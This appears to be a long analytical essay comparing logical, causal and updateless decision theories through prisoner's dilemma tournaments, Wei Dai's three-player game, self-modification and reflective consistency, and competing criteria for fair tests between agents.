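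Another objection is that a simple prisoner's dilemma may be easy enough for both agents to follow the ideal theory exactly, even if they only approximate it elsewhere. The post replies that the agents would also have to divide easy problems from hard ones in exactly the same way, because it identifies each node with a complete table of situations and recommended acts, and tables that differ in a single row are different nodes. This reply is the least convincing part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two calculators may differ in design and still have to agree on a sum. If one of them goes wrong only on very long divisions, both should presumably still count as computing the same thing when they add.

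One commenter objected to the whole approach on similar grounds, arguing that logical nodes are practical devices for modelling what happens when an agent decides. On this view, different agents may draw the nodes differently, and the history of an agent's software doesn't determine them. An agent could then use one node for "what agents like us decide here", add noise for each agent's errors, and recover the correlation. That seems to me to describe correctly how people draw such diagrams, but it gives no rule for when two agents are alike enough to share a node.

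In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on functional decision theory, an agent cooperates with an opponent that runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. According to the LessWrong post, the paper does not explain why a close approximation is enough.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) helps to locate the gap. Choosing a decision rule instead of a single act doesn't by itself produce cooperation with a twin, because the agent's rule has no physical effect on the twin's. Cooperation here depends entirely on the logical notion of cause, which still has no formal theory.

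Differences in situation can matter as much as differences in code. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers changing the theory's recommendation only for agents with exactly its own beliefs and observations. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one as guard and the other as inmate. On a strict reading, an LDT agent in the open place might not need a variant algorithm, because being told "you are the newcomer" could be enough to separate its decision from the other 98. An updateless agent can avoid this by choosing a single policy for all roles before it learns its own, such as "cooperate as guard and cooperate as inmate".

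People are worse placed than programs to judge their correlation with other agents. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai notes that updateless decision theory assumes an agent has access to its own source code, so it could in principle treat its correlation with another agent as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans lack this access, and Dai lists how they should reason about these correlations as another unsolved problem.

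With a sturdier correlation, evidential logical agents with different code could go on cooperating in the anonymous pool, and the CDT agent would collect its full 297 points from them. If the causal version is as brittle as the post claims, agents with different code would all defect and the CDT agent would gain nothing.

### Similarity and knowledge of code

One reader of Dai's 2023 post expected cooperation between agents that are alike to be fragile, since a small change in the code or in one agent's circumstances could disrupt it. The reader contrasted this with cooperation between agents that know each other's source code, which doesn't require them to be alike.

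The programs that Barasz and colleagues built cooperate based on what they learn from reading each other's code. Entrants in the anonymous tournament can't do this and can rely only on their similarity to one another, so an LDT defender can't use those programs to answer Dai.

The same reader suspected that likeness is less fragile in Newcomb's problem, where one party is a simulation of the other, but wasn't sure why. The diagrams of approximations suggest that this is because a predictor modelling a particular agent approximates that agent, mistakes included, so its forecast depends on the agent's own algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens this dependence without eliminating it, which is plausible for such a predictor. Two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma are each approximating a shared ideal, not modelling each other. LDT-Prime could therefore lose its link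 to 98 similar agents but keep its link to Newcomb's predictor, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. If the predictor were only a good judge of character who had never modelled LDT-Prime in detail, that link might break too, and LDT-Prime would then take both boxes.

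## Which agent to enter, and whether a logical agent would turn itself into a causal one

In the 99-to-1 tournament, every agent arrives with a fixed decision theory. Wei Dai's original game of August 2009 has only three players, and you design one of them, so you have to choose which theory it will follow. If you have to play in person, you also have to consider whether you would want to replace your own decision theory.

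### The game with three players

Dai described the game in the comments on a post by Yudkowsky (2009), *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which gave a quick summary of the theory. Omega is the host, and the game goes as follows:

1. Omega builds two timeless agents that can't change their own code. One wants as many paperclips as possible, and the other wants as many staples as possible.
2. You design a third agent. Omega shows its code to the other two, which Dai thought only fair, since you know how they work.
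3. Omega picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Neither knows which of the other two it is facing.

The payoffs are T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. Omega's agents have different goals so that neither gains from the other's winnings. Seventeen years later, a reader argued that this difference in goals explains the trouble. The formal versions of updateless decision theory developed since 2009 were meant for games in which all the players want the same outcome, and players in a prisoner's dilemma don't.

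Suppose you enter a CDT agent. Each timeless agent has an even chance of facing the other timeless agent, which will make the same move as it does, or your agent, which will defect. Its options are worth

$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac12 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 2.5 \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$$

The timeless agents cooperate, so your agent gets 6 if Omega picks it. If you enter a timeless agent instead, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. Dai concluded that you should enter the CDT agent whichever theory you follow yourself. Your choice of agent physically affects the others because they read its code, so causal and timeless reasoning agree about the consequences of that choice.

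This result depends on the payoffs. Half of a timeless agent's possible opponents are timeless, which is above the cooperation threshold of 1/5 here. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold would be 1/2, and the timeless agents would have no reason to prefer either move.

Yudkowsky asked how the two timeless agents could have got into the game, other than by an act of Omega, if the sensible thing is always to enter a CDT agent. The scores suggest that it isn't always sensible. If three designers each enter one agent under the same rules, and the other two have entered one timeless agent and one CDT agent, the third designer would get 2.5 with a timeless agent. A second CDT agent would get only 1, because the timeless agent would have nobody to cooperate with and would defect. Entering a CDT agent is the best choice only when both of the others are timeless. If all three designers make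 the same choice, they get 5 each with timeless agents and 1 each with CDT agents.

### Reflective consistency

A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky treats this as a strong requirement for any AI that can modify itself. He thinks that if an agent needs to bind itself in advance, that is a sign its theory falls short. He claimed that timeless decision theory meets the requirement on fair problems, whose payoffs don't depend on an agent's exact algorithm.

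Dai's game seemed to refute this. Suppose you are a timeless agent, you take the third place yourself, and you can rewrite your code before the other two read it. You get 5 if you leave your code unchanged and 6 if you turn yourself into an agent that defects in this game. Omega's agents can't rewrite themselves, so your choice to rewrite yourself doesn't mean they will too. If the stakes are high enough to justify the effort, you would give up timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky said that if he wanted to defend his claim, he would place the game outside the class of problems it covered, but he found the dilemma interesting anyway.

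Timeless decision theory also fails the requirement in counterfactual mugging, because before the coin toss a timeless agent would want to be an agent that pays if it loses. One participant in the 2009 discussion gave this as a reason not to become a timeless agent. An updateless agent avoids the problem.

### Defecting as a deterrent

Yudkowsky was replying to this game when he suggested deterring CDT players with a threat to defect. Below, your payoff is listed first, then the payoff to each of Omega's agents.

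| | Omega's agents cooperate regardless | Omega's agents defect if you enter a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| **You enter a CDT agent** | 6, 2.5 | 1, 1 |
| **You enter a timeless agent** | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If you ignore the threat, each of Omega's agents gets 1 instead of 2.5. If the threat persuades you, they never have to carry it out, and they get 5. The threat doesn't have to be very believable to persuade you. If you think they will carry it out with probability t, a CDT agent is worth 6 − 5t to you, which is less than 5 when t exceeds 1/5.

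Dai replied that this leaves at least two equilibria if you are a timeless agent. In one, you enter a CDT agent and the others tolerate it. In the other, they would defect against a CDT agent, so you enter a timeless one. Nobody gains by changing plans alone in either case, and Dai asked how you are supposed to choose between them.

Game theorists usually discount threats that would hurt whoever carries them out, and once your CDT agent is in the game, Omega's agents do better by cooperating. An agent that chooses its policy in advance might stick to the threat anyway. But you could be just as determined to enter a CDT agent whatever they threaten, and if neither side gives way, everyone gets 1. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* treats this as a general problem for updateless agents. Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium assume that they learn what to expect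 from each other by playing repeatedly. An updateless agent chooses its policy without that experience, so it is much less able to tell which equilibrium it is in.

Dai tried to rule out the threat by changing the game. In the new version, Omega builds its agents after you have designed yours and writes your agent's code into them as a given. They don't know that you exist, so they have nobody to threaten. Yudkowsky answered that they might infer your existence, because a timeless agent could work out that someone must have decided to enter an agent that defects. Dai replied that he meant to fix the agents' prior beliefs, which even a timeless agent can't declare mistaken, but admitted that this made the example less convincing.

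### Causal agents that nobody chose

A threat can't deter a mutant like Bob, whom nobody chose to send. Before they adopt the threat, timeless agents therefore have to ask where the CDT agents they might meet come from. Let w be the share of them that someone would have replaced with timeless agents if threatened. In Dai's game, the threat pays when

$$5w + 1(1-w) > 2.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac38$$

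The same policy looks much worse in the 99-to-1 tournament. Cooperating despite the CDT agent earns each LDT agent 196 points. If the threat works, an LDT agent takes the CDT agent's place and everyone gets 198. If it fails, everyone gets 99. The threat pays when

$$198w + 99(1-w) > 196 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w > \tfrac{97}{99} \approx 0.98$$

With Dai's payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 in the big tournament, the figure is about 0.99, so the size of the pool makes deterrence unattractive. A lone CDT agent lowers each LDT agent's score by only 2 points there, while in the three-player game it halves each timeless agent's payoff.

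One reader of Dai's 2023 post suggested that logical agents would all defect to discourage anyone from creating CDT agents, but only where this would work. In a single dilemma after which all the agents cease to exist, the logical agents would cooperate and the CDT agents would do better. In another discussion, a commenter distinguished CDT agents that arise spontaneously, which are no different from rocks or other natural phenomena, from defectors that someone sends in because they have worked out that the logical agents will cooperate. The second case resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player known to refuse bad offers may get better ones. The distinction seems right, but an LDT agent in an anonymous pool would have to know a good deal about its opponents' history to apply it.

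### Who moves first in logical order

In an ordinary game with successive moves, you can predict the outcome by working backwards from the last move. Dai realised that this doesn't work for timeless agents. The physical order of their moves doesn't determine which of them has to take the other's decision as given, so they need a logical order.

He suggested that it might depend on who can simulate whom. Suppose agent A can simulate agent B, but B can't simulate A. A can work out B's move and has to take it as given. B can choose its move knowing that A will respond to it. B therefore moves first in logical order, even if A acts earlier in time.

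Moving second can be a disadvantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A CDT agent in Dai's game benefits in a similar way, since the timeless agents can see from its code that it will defect and that nothing they do will change this.

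If logical order works like this, A does worse because it can compute more. Dai found this suspicious. He thought a rational agent shouldn't regret having more computing power, since it can always use less. But he also saw that a timeless agent might not be able to safely use less, because its opponents might decide to use less too, or might distrust an agent that couldn't simulate them. He called this the problem of "stupid winners".

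Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded that timeless decision theory has this problem. Both players want to move first, which he took as a strong sign that neither will and that no fixed order exists. He also doubted that agents would compete to be less capable, because working through an opponent's reasoning in simple games takes very little computing power, and an agent without even that much couldn't follow the theory. Other commenters gave cases where moving second helps, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows the other's move can always win.

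Dai also described a prisoner's dilemma that two similar but not identical agents play in turn. The second agent can simulate the first exactly, and does so before choosing. Since it then knows the first agent's move, it no longer treats that move as depending on its own, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each gets 1, while two agents who relied on their similarity could each have got 2. When someone asked why the second agent would provoke mutual defection, Dai replied that in his own formulation of updateless decision theory it has no choice, because the agent can't control how it reasons about mathematical facts. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* mentions a related puzzle, Agent Simulates Predictor, as a sign that uncertainty about logical facts and the choice between equilibria are deeply connected.

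When both sides can make commitments, Yudkowsky proposed that agents should mostly ignore threats, because giving in encourages people to make them. He also proposed that they should respond to offers that leave both sides better off. This advice doesn't clearly favour either side in Dai's game. Omega's agents could see a CDT entrant as an attempt to extort 6 points from them, but you could see their plan to defect as a threat that you should ignore.

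### Turning into a causal agent

In another version of the game, Omega's agents read your code and move first, and you learn their move before making your own. If you follow CDT, you reason that your choice can't affect a move they have already made, so you defect. They know this and cooperate for an expected 2.5. Dai argued that if you were a timeless agent, you would turn yourself into a CDT agent before the game began.

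Yudkowsky said that a timeless decision theory agent should never turn itself into a causal one. Timeless decision theory is supposed to give the same answer at different times, so any reason to turn into an agent that defects should already be a reason to defect. He thought one could replace "self-modify" with "play D" in every step of Dai's argument.

Dai answered that changing its code makes an agent indistinguishable from players who were CDT agents all along, so Omega's agents can't treat it differently. A timeless agent that only decided to defect wouldn't get this benefit, because the others would read its code and could respond to it.

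Omega's agents could still threaten to defect against anyone who self-modifies, and you could resolve to self-modify anyway. To break the tie, Dai supposed that everyone knows Omega mostly invites CDT agents. Omega's agents see your code only after any change, so they can punish converts only by punishing every player with CDT code. By the earlier calculations, this is no longer worthwhile once potential converts make up less than 3/8 of those players. This supports Dai's intuition, though he didn't do the calculation himself and wasn't sure how to define a credible threat between timeless agents.

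Another commenter pointed out that others can still infer that an agent with CDT code is probably a timeless agent in disguise. The more timeless agents rewrite themselves as CDT agents, the less convincing CDT code becomes, so only a limited number of agents can benefit from looking like one. Dai agreed that this might help explain how timeless agents bargain with each other, but he was asking whether those of us who aren't timeless agents yet should want to become them.

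### Why neither kind of agent switches

This question became central to the 2023 version, in which a few CDT agents live among many logical ones. In a comment on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a reader objected that cooperation would collapse if the updateless agents could silently change their own code. Dai disagreed. An updateless agent would reason that if it turned itself into a CDT agent, the other updateless agents would do the same, and it would be worse off. The scores in the 99-to-1 tournament bear this out:

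| Agent considering a switch | Score if it stays | Score if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | 297 | 198 |
| LDT agent, by its own reasoning | 196 | 99 |
| LDT agent, by causal reasoning | 196 | 295 |

The CDT agent stays as it is because it would lose 99 points by joining the cooperators. In the 2009 game, even a timeless agent has reason to switch to CDT, because Dai stipulated that Omega's agents can't change their code.

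If its opponents could recognise it more than half the time, though, the CDT agent would do better to become an LDT agent.

One reader of the 2023 post denied that the example shows reflective inconsistency. The reader compared the two kinds of agent to a large group and a small one, each choosing the strategy with the best average score for its own members. The small group does better by defecting, but a member of the large group who turned selfish would harm the others, so a member who cares about them wouldn't do it. Dai didn't accept that timeless agents care about each other in this way. He thought that one timeless agent would take over another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself. He also pointed out that being in the minority doesn't always help, since everyone defects in the three-player game with two CDT agents and one timeless agent.

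Another reader asked whether an updateless agent could gain the same advantage without switching. If all the agents are updateless, but 99 percent are in blue rooms and 1 percent are in red ones, an agent in a red room might reason that its small minority can defect while the majority keeps cooperating. In a tournament of 100, the one agent in a red room would score 297 this way.

The reader added that this works only if the agents already know their rooms when they choose their policies. Suppose they choose before they find out. The policy "defect in red, cooperate in blue" gives an agent a 1 in 100 chance of 297 points and a 99 in 100 chance of 196:

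$$\tfrac{1}{100} \times 297 + \tfrac{99}{100} \times 196 = 197.01$$

Cooperating in both rooms gives 198 points for certain, so they all choose to cooperate. An updateless agent that later learns its room still cooperates, even when the room is red and it could have had 99 more points.

### A causal agent that expects Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky had argued that a CDT agent goes logically first but loses in Newcomb's problem as a result. Dai replied that a CDT agent that expected to face the problem would modify itself to avoid losing. He asked whether it was worse if a timeless agent wouldn't modify itself to win Dai's game.

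A CDT agent changes itself only when the change will cause something good. Suppose it can rewrite its code on Monday. If the predictor will examine it on Tuesday, becoming a one-boxer will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and fill the opaque box. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, the rewrite can't change what's in the box, and one-boxing would only cost the agent $1,000. The agent therefore rewrites itself to take one box when the prediction is made after Monday and both boxes when it was made before, even if the predictor knew on Sunday that the agent would be able to rewrite itself. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the result "a crippled and inelegant form of TDT".

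The same is true of twins. If a CDT agent knows that someone will copy it on Tuesday and pair it with the copy, it can rewrite itself on Monday so that both cooperate and score 2 each instead of 1. It has no reason to cooperate with a twin that already existed on Sunday. CDT agents can therefore produce a pool of mutual cooperators by rewriting themselves before anyone copies them. A CDT agent that enters the anonymous tournament later still has no reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator, because that wouldn't change how its 99 opponents behave.

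Self-modification therefore doesn't always lead towards LDT. The CDT agent in Newcomb's problem and the timeless agent in Dai's game both rewrite themselves because another party will read their code. Newcomb's predictor rewards an agent for having code that one-boxes. Omega's timeless agents would like to punish an agent for having CDT code, but can't without also defecting against each other.

### Agents that haggle

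Vanessa Kosoy, who researches mathematical theories of learning agents, proposed a solution in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. She analysed the three-player game using agents she called infra-Bayesian hagglers. Each agent first demands the best payoff it could possibly get, then gradually lowers its demand. When one or more agents can guarantee their current demands, they form a coalition and lock in their moves. The others keep lowering their demands.

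The outcome depends on how fast each agent gives ground. Every agent starts out wanting 6:

- If all three are identical, their demands reach 5 together. They can guarantee this by all cooperating, so they do.
- If two give ground at the same pace and the third is much more stubborn, the two can't get 5, because the third is still holding out for 6. When their demands fall to 2.5, they can guarantee that much by cooperating whatever the third does. The third then defects and gets 6.
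- If all three move at very different speeds, no two of them are ready to settle at the same time. Each ends up with the 1 point it can guarantee on its own by defecting, and everyone defects.

Kosoy treated a CDT agent as a slow learner that picks a faster learning method for playing individual games. In an ordinary two-player dilemma, it would choose to become a haggler. In the three-player game, it could become a stubborn haggler, which does no worse than CDT. A CDT agent could therefore adopt the newer theory and keep its 6 points, which Dai's puzzle had seemed to rule out.

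But an agent now gains by being stubborn, and agents that can all choose how stubborn to be are playing something like Chicken. Kosoy argued that no theory can escape this, because any sensible driver swerves for a rock. If an ideal theory gave a unique outcome in every game, two of its followers playing Chicken would have to share the risk or the loss equally, and a rock would do better against them than they do against each other. She therefore expected that no choice of prior beliefs, which partly determine how stubborn an agent is, would be best in every situation. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory, so it doesn't raise the same puzzle as a CDT agent with good reasons to stay as it is.

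Kosoy's analysis was unpublished, and she corrected some of her claims during the exchange. She withdrew a claim that hagglers always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Dai found her account of the three-player game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy answered that the choice was clearly subjective, since an agent does better in a given world the more weight its prior gives that world.

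## What counts as a fair test

There is more than one way to compare the scores of LDT and CDT agents, and the choice of method decides who wins. Here are three comparisons with anonymous players and payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies | Scores | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank within the pool of 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent | The whole tournament | Nothing, but the two kinds meet slightly different opponents | CDT 297, LDT 196 | CDT |
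| Substitution test: one open place among 98 LDT agents | The other 98 entrants | Who takes the open place | CDT 294, LDT 196 | CDT |
| A pool of 100 LDT agents against a separate pool of 100 CDT agents | The rules and the number of entrants | All 100 entrants | LDT 198 each, CDT 99 each | LDT |

Someone entering one agent in an existing tournament should use the substitution test. Someone building all 100 agents should compare the whole pools, where LDT agents meet only cooperators and CDT agents meet only defectors.

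### One blank place

Jaime Sevilla, who defended the LDT agents in the comments under Yudkowsky's article, proposed describing the whole situation with one blank in it, such as "{blank} against a CDT agent and 100 LDT agents". The tester then fills the blank with different agents and compares their scores. If the tester also changes the rest of the description, the agents are taking different tests.

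The rule came out of a discussion of Sevilla's own first comment, which gave an LDT agent 198 points and a CDT agent in its place 100. Those figures are correct if each agent plays 99 agents of its own kind and one of the other kind. Yudkowsky replied that a CDT agent wouldn't accept this as a symmetrical test, and Sevilla agreed that it wasn't fair.

But the rule doesn't help LDT. In Sevilla's example, an LDT agent in the blank scores 2 against each of the 100 LDT agents and 0 against the CDT agent, for a total of 200. A CDT agent in the blank scores 3 against each LDT agent and 1 against the other CDT agent, for a total of 301.

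The rule also seems to exclude the comparison of whole pools, the only one of the three that LDT wins. But it could allow that comparison if a description may use the blank more than once. In "{blank} against 99 copies of {blank}", only the agent in the blank varies, and an LDT agent scores 198 to a CDT agent's 99. Sevilla didn't discuss descriptions like this, but they matter because Newcomb's problem is one of them. The agent in the blank chooses the boxes, and the predictor bases its forecast on that same agent.

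### Paying agents to beat a rival

Sevilla also pointed out that rewarding agents for outscoring the CDT agent changes the game. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in real competitions. Organisers usually reward the top places because paying in proportion to points is impractical, partly because it would pay people merely for entering. But once rank matters, an entrant gains when a rival does badly. Suppose players could sometimes secretly take 100 points from an opponent without changing their own score. Only an entrant that wanted a high rank would have a reason to do it. Oesterheld guesses that the effect is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other without losing many points themselves.

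He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups at random. Each agent plays only members of the other group, and the organisers rank each group separately, so no agent plays anyone it is ranked against. Suppose the pool of 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent splits into two groups of 50. Every agent in the CDT agent's group then plays the same 50 LDT agents. The CDT agent scores 150, and the 49 LDT agents in its group score 100 each. The CDT agent therefore still leads by 1 point per game when both kinds face identical opponents in a single tournament.

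Oesterheld says that the split removes the incentive for spite entirely. That holds when the entrants choose independently, but correlated entrants can still hurt a rival they never play. If the LDT algorithm output "defect", the 50 LDT agents in the other group would defect against the CDT agent too, and everyone in the CDT agent's group would score 50. LDT agents that cared only about rank might give up half their points to tie with the CDT agent instead of losing to it.

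### Rewarding the decision or the algorithm

LDT's proponents have a different complaint, that the substitution test is unfair to the LDT agent. They call a problem fair if its payoffs depend on agents' decisions and not on their algorithms.

The definition is partly a response to causal decision theorists, whose standard defence of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is a similar complaint, that the predictor rewards irrational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone can always construct a problem that rewards a bad theory, but they deny that Newcomb's problem is like this, because its predictor responds only to a forecast of the agent's decision. Any agent that predictably takes one box gets the million, however it reaches that decision. They add that even if agents cannot choose which decision procedure they run, it is much harder to argue that they cannot choose what they do.

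Yudkowsky had earlier described how this idea of fairness widens the usual one. Ordinary decision theory assumes that payoffs depend only on the act. In a wider class of problems, such as Newcomb's problem, payoffs can depend on the type of decision the agent makes, given the kind of agent it is. In a still wider class, they can also depend on what the agent would decide in different situations. For example, an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma could respond to whether the agent would cooperate on condition that the opponent did. In all of these classes, the agent's reasons for its decision don't affect its payoff.

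### Two ways of holding the opponents fixed

If payoffs depend only on decisions, two agents that make the same decision in the same situation should get the same payoff. This is easy to check when both agents actually make that decision. In the open place among 98 LDT agents, every agent that cooperates scores 196, and every agent that actually defects scores 294. The LDT agent never defects there, so people have to imagine what it would score if it did.

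When imagining a different choice, a causal decision theorist holds the other players' moves fixed, while a logical decision theorist holds their algorithms fixed, so their moves change along with its own.

| Agent in the open place | Cooperates | Defects, on the causal view | Defects, on the logical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT agent** | 196 | 294 | 294 |
| **LDT agent** | 196 | 294 | 98 |

On the causal view, both agents could have scored 294, so the LDT agent chose badly. On the logical view, the LDT agent could score only 196 or 98, and it chose well, but the CDT agent had better options.

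An experiment wouldn't settle this dispute. Someone could intercept an LDT agent's move at the last moment and change it to "defect". Its opponents would still cooperate, and it would score 294. Alternatively, someone could rewrite the algorithm in all 99 agents so that it outputs "defect", and the agent would score 98. These experiments correspond to the interventions in the formulas for CDT and FDT, respectively. Both sides would predict both results correctly, but they would still disagree about which experiment shows what would have happened if the agent had defected.

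In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer usually finds a full box and the two-boxer usually finds an empty one. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that the players faced different options, just as a logical decision theorist says about the tournament. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an influential reply of this kind, that the CDT agent makes the best of its situation, given what the box already contains, and the one-boxer doesn't.

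| Test | Causal view | Logical view |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Unfair, because the agents find different amounts in the box | Fair |
| A pool of LDT agents and a pool of CDT agents | Unfair, because the agents meet different moves | Fair |
| One open place among 98 LDT agents | Fair | Unfair, because the opponents mirror only one of the agents |

Defenders of each theory accept the tests that their theory wins. This is principled, because each side applies its own account of what an agent's options are, but it means that neither can persuade the other by calling a test fair.

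### The $20 bill and the orphanage

Yudkowsky illustrates the charge of unfairness with a thought experiment. A CDT agent and an LDT agent come across a $20 bill in the street. If the LDT algorithm's output is to pick up the bill, then Omega bombed an orphanage two days earlier. The LDT agent leaves the money alone. The CDT agent picks it up, laughs that Omega has already gone, and scolds the LDT agent for passing up $20 that anyone could have had.

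The CDT agent considers this a fair test because picking up a bill can't cause a bombing two days earlier. From the LDT agent's point of view, picking up the bill would have meant $20 for the CDT agent, but $20 and a bombed orphanage for the LDT agent. The LDT algorithm's output was to leave the bill, so Omega bombed nothing and the CDT agent got its $20.

Yudkowsky thinks something very similar happens to an LDT agent in the open place. On his account, CDT agents can mistake an unfair problem for a fair one because they don't see dependencies of this kind.

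However, he concedes that the example refutes one of the claims made for LDT. Its proponents had said that the fair problems on which LDT agents end up rich include every fair problem for CDT agents, plus others. The $20 bill is a counterexample, because it is fair by CDT's standard and LDT agents don't end up rich on it. The reverse inclusion also fails if the causal side is right to call Newcomb's problem unfair by CDT's standard, since LDT agents do end up rich on that one. LDT's proponents can still make the much weaker claim that LDT does best on every problem that is fair by LDT's standard.

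The tournament is also harder to dismiss than the $20 bill, because Omega singles out one algorithm for punishment and nobody in the tournament targets anyone. The 98 LDT agents play for their own points, can't tell who has taken the open place, and would play the same way against any newcomer. An LDT newcomer is at a disadvantage only because its opponents happen to be LDT agents too. It seems reasonable to ignore a problem that requires a powerful being to punish one decision theory, but less so to ignore one that could arise wherever LDT had become common.

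In the tournament, the correlation lets the LDT agents score 196 instead of the 98 they would get if they all chose independently and defected. Omega's threat, by contrast, brings them no benefit.

Both problems would be fair by LDT's standard if the outcome depended on the algorithm of whichever agent is present, rather than on the LDT algorithm in particular. If Omega bombs the orphanage when the passer-by's own algorithm outputs "pick it up", the CDT agent takes the $20, and the orphanage has already been bombed. If the 98 opponents mirror whoever takes the open place, the CDT agent scores 98 and the LDT agent 196. But these are now versions of Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist could object that the agents face different circumstances.

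### Different payoffs for different algorithms

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2009 about Wei Dai's three-player game. He said he could exclude the game from the problems that timeless decision theory covers, because Omega's agents respond to how your agent's decision depends on theirs, not directly to whether it cooperates or defects.

With Dai's payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, an agent whose move doesn't depend on the timeless agents' moves gets 5 by cooperating with them and 6 by defecting. A timeless agent gets 5 by cooperating but would get 1 by defecting, because the other timeless agents would defect too. The payoff for a move therefore depends on the algorithm that chooses it, and Yudkowsky concluded that the game breaks the condition under which timeless decision theory is automatically reflectively consistent.

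He acknowledged that the original theory was for straightforward dilemmas, in which Omega's behaviour is a direct function of the player's. This protects the theory by narrowing its claims. They don't extend to contests between agents that reason about each other's reasoning, though such contests are a natural place to want a theory of this kind.

It also isn't clear that the game is unfair by the wider definition, which lets payoffs depend on what an agent would decide in different situations. "Defect whatever the others decide" looks like a policy for deciding in different situations. If it is, Dai's game is fair and the timeless agent has the worse policy, but if it only describes how the agent's algorithm works, the game is unfair. The definition is hard to apply here because the players observe nothing before they move. The situations would have to differ in what the other players' algorithms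 output, and there is no settled account of how to reason about such differences.

### Games of shared interests

Another way to restrict the problems is by the players' goals. According to a reader's 2026 comment on Dai's game, the formal versions of updateless decision theory suit games of shared interests, which don't include the prisoner's dilemma. Games of shared interests include Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver, in which a driver must decide whether to turn off at a junction without remembering whether he has already passed one.

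*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, an earlier forum post, explains why shared interests make such a difference. If all the players have the same utility function and follow the joint plan that maximises it, no player can raise the common payoff by departing from the plan alone, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a joint plan to cooperate gives each player 2, but a player who abandons it alone gets 3.

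Shared interests would also remove the CDT agent's lead in the tournament. Suppose all 100 agents wanted the pool to score as many points as possible. If the CDT agent defected against a cooperator, it would gain 1 point and its opponent would lose 2, so it would cooperate for purely causal reasons. Each agent would score 198, and the pool's total would be 19,800 instead of 19,701.

The post's author had long told people that updateless decision theory was unusable in real life because it required proofs about other people's minds. In games of shared interests, an agent can follow the theory without such proofs if the other players are rational enough, since nobody has a reason to cheat. One reader pointed out that the agent may still do badly if the others aren't following the theory. In a game from the same discussion, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two buttons. They win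 $100 each if both press the first button, $200 each if both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. If Bob is going to press the first button, Alice gets nothing by pressing the second, even though they would both win the most if he pressed it too.

The author aimed to find "the natural boundaries of decision theory within game theory", and thought the prisoner's dilemma fell outside them and might be better treated later as a bargaining problem. But the author found it a bit worrying that this excluded even the perfectly symmetric dilemma, and admitted to repeatedly changing position on the whole idea.

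Requiring the players to share interests would be an attractive test of fairness, because anyone can check the payoffs without imagining what would have happened if an algorithm had produced a different output. But the test would be a serious problem for LDT, because it excludes both the tournament and the dilemma against an exact twin, the first example Yudkowsky and Soares give in support of their theory. It doesn't exclude the $20 bill, where the agent has no other player to conflict with.

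### Why no agent wins every test

The comparison has to be limited to fair problems in some way, because someone can always design a problem that rewards agents just for using a rival theory, as Oesterheld and Conitzer note, citing a 2021 paper by Skalse.

Two rival kinds of CliqueBot produce a similar result without a separate judge to hand out rewards. Suppose an agent joins 98 CliqueBots of one kind. A CliqueBot of the same kind scores 196, but any other agent scores at most 98 because all of its opponents defect. If the 98 opponents are of the other kind, only a copy of them scores 196. A program can't be an exact copy of both kinds, so no program can get the top score in both tests.

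Even a single set of opponents may have no best reply. When orthonormal introduced the three-player puzzle, a reader described a program that searches its opponent's code for the largest whole number. It then draws a random number and cooperates if the number in the code is larger. Suppose that the random number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and that the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent that always defects, and whose code contains N as its largest number, expects to score

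$$3 - 2^{\,2-N}$$

Its expected score is 2 points if N is 2, and about 2.996 if N is 10. A larger number always raises the score a little, so any agent could do better with a larger one in its code.

LDT's proponents can call all of these problems unfair, because the payoffs depend on the name of a theory or the text of a program. The tournament is harder to call unfair because the LDT agents' opponents don't check what theory or program anyone is using.

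### Losing money that an agent could have kept

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest looking for cases in which an agent voluntarily loses money when it could have walked away without losing anything. This test doesn't rank agents against each other.

In their main example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer can take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. Whichever box the buyer chooses therefore has a 25 percent chance of containing the money, so the expected result of buying is

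$$0.25 \times \$3 - \$1 = -\$0.25$$

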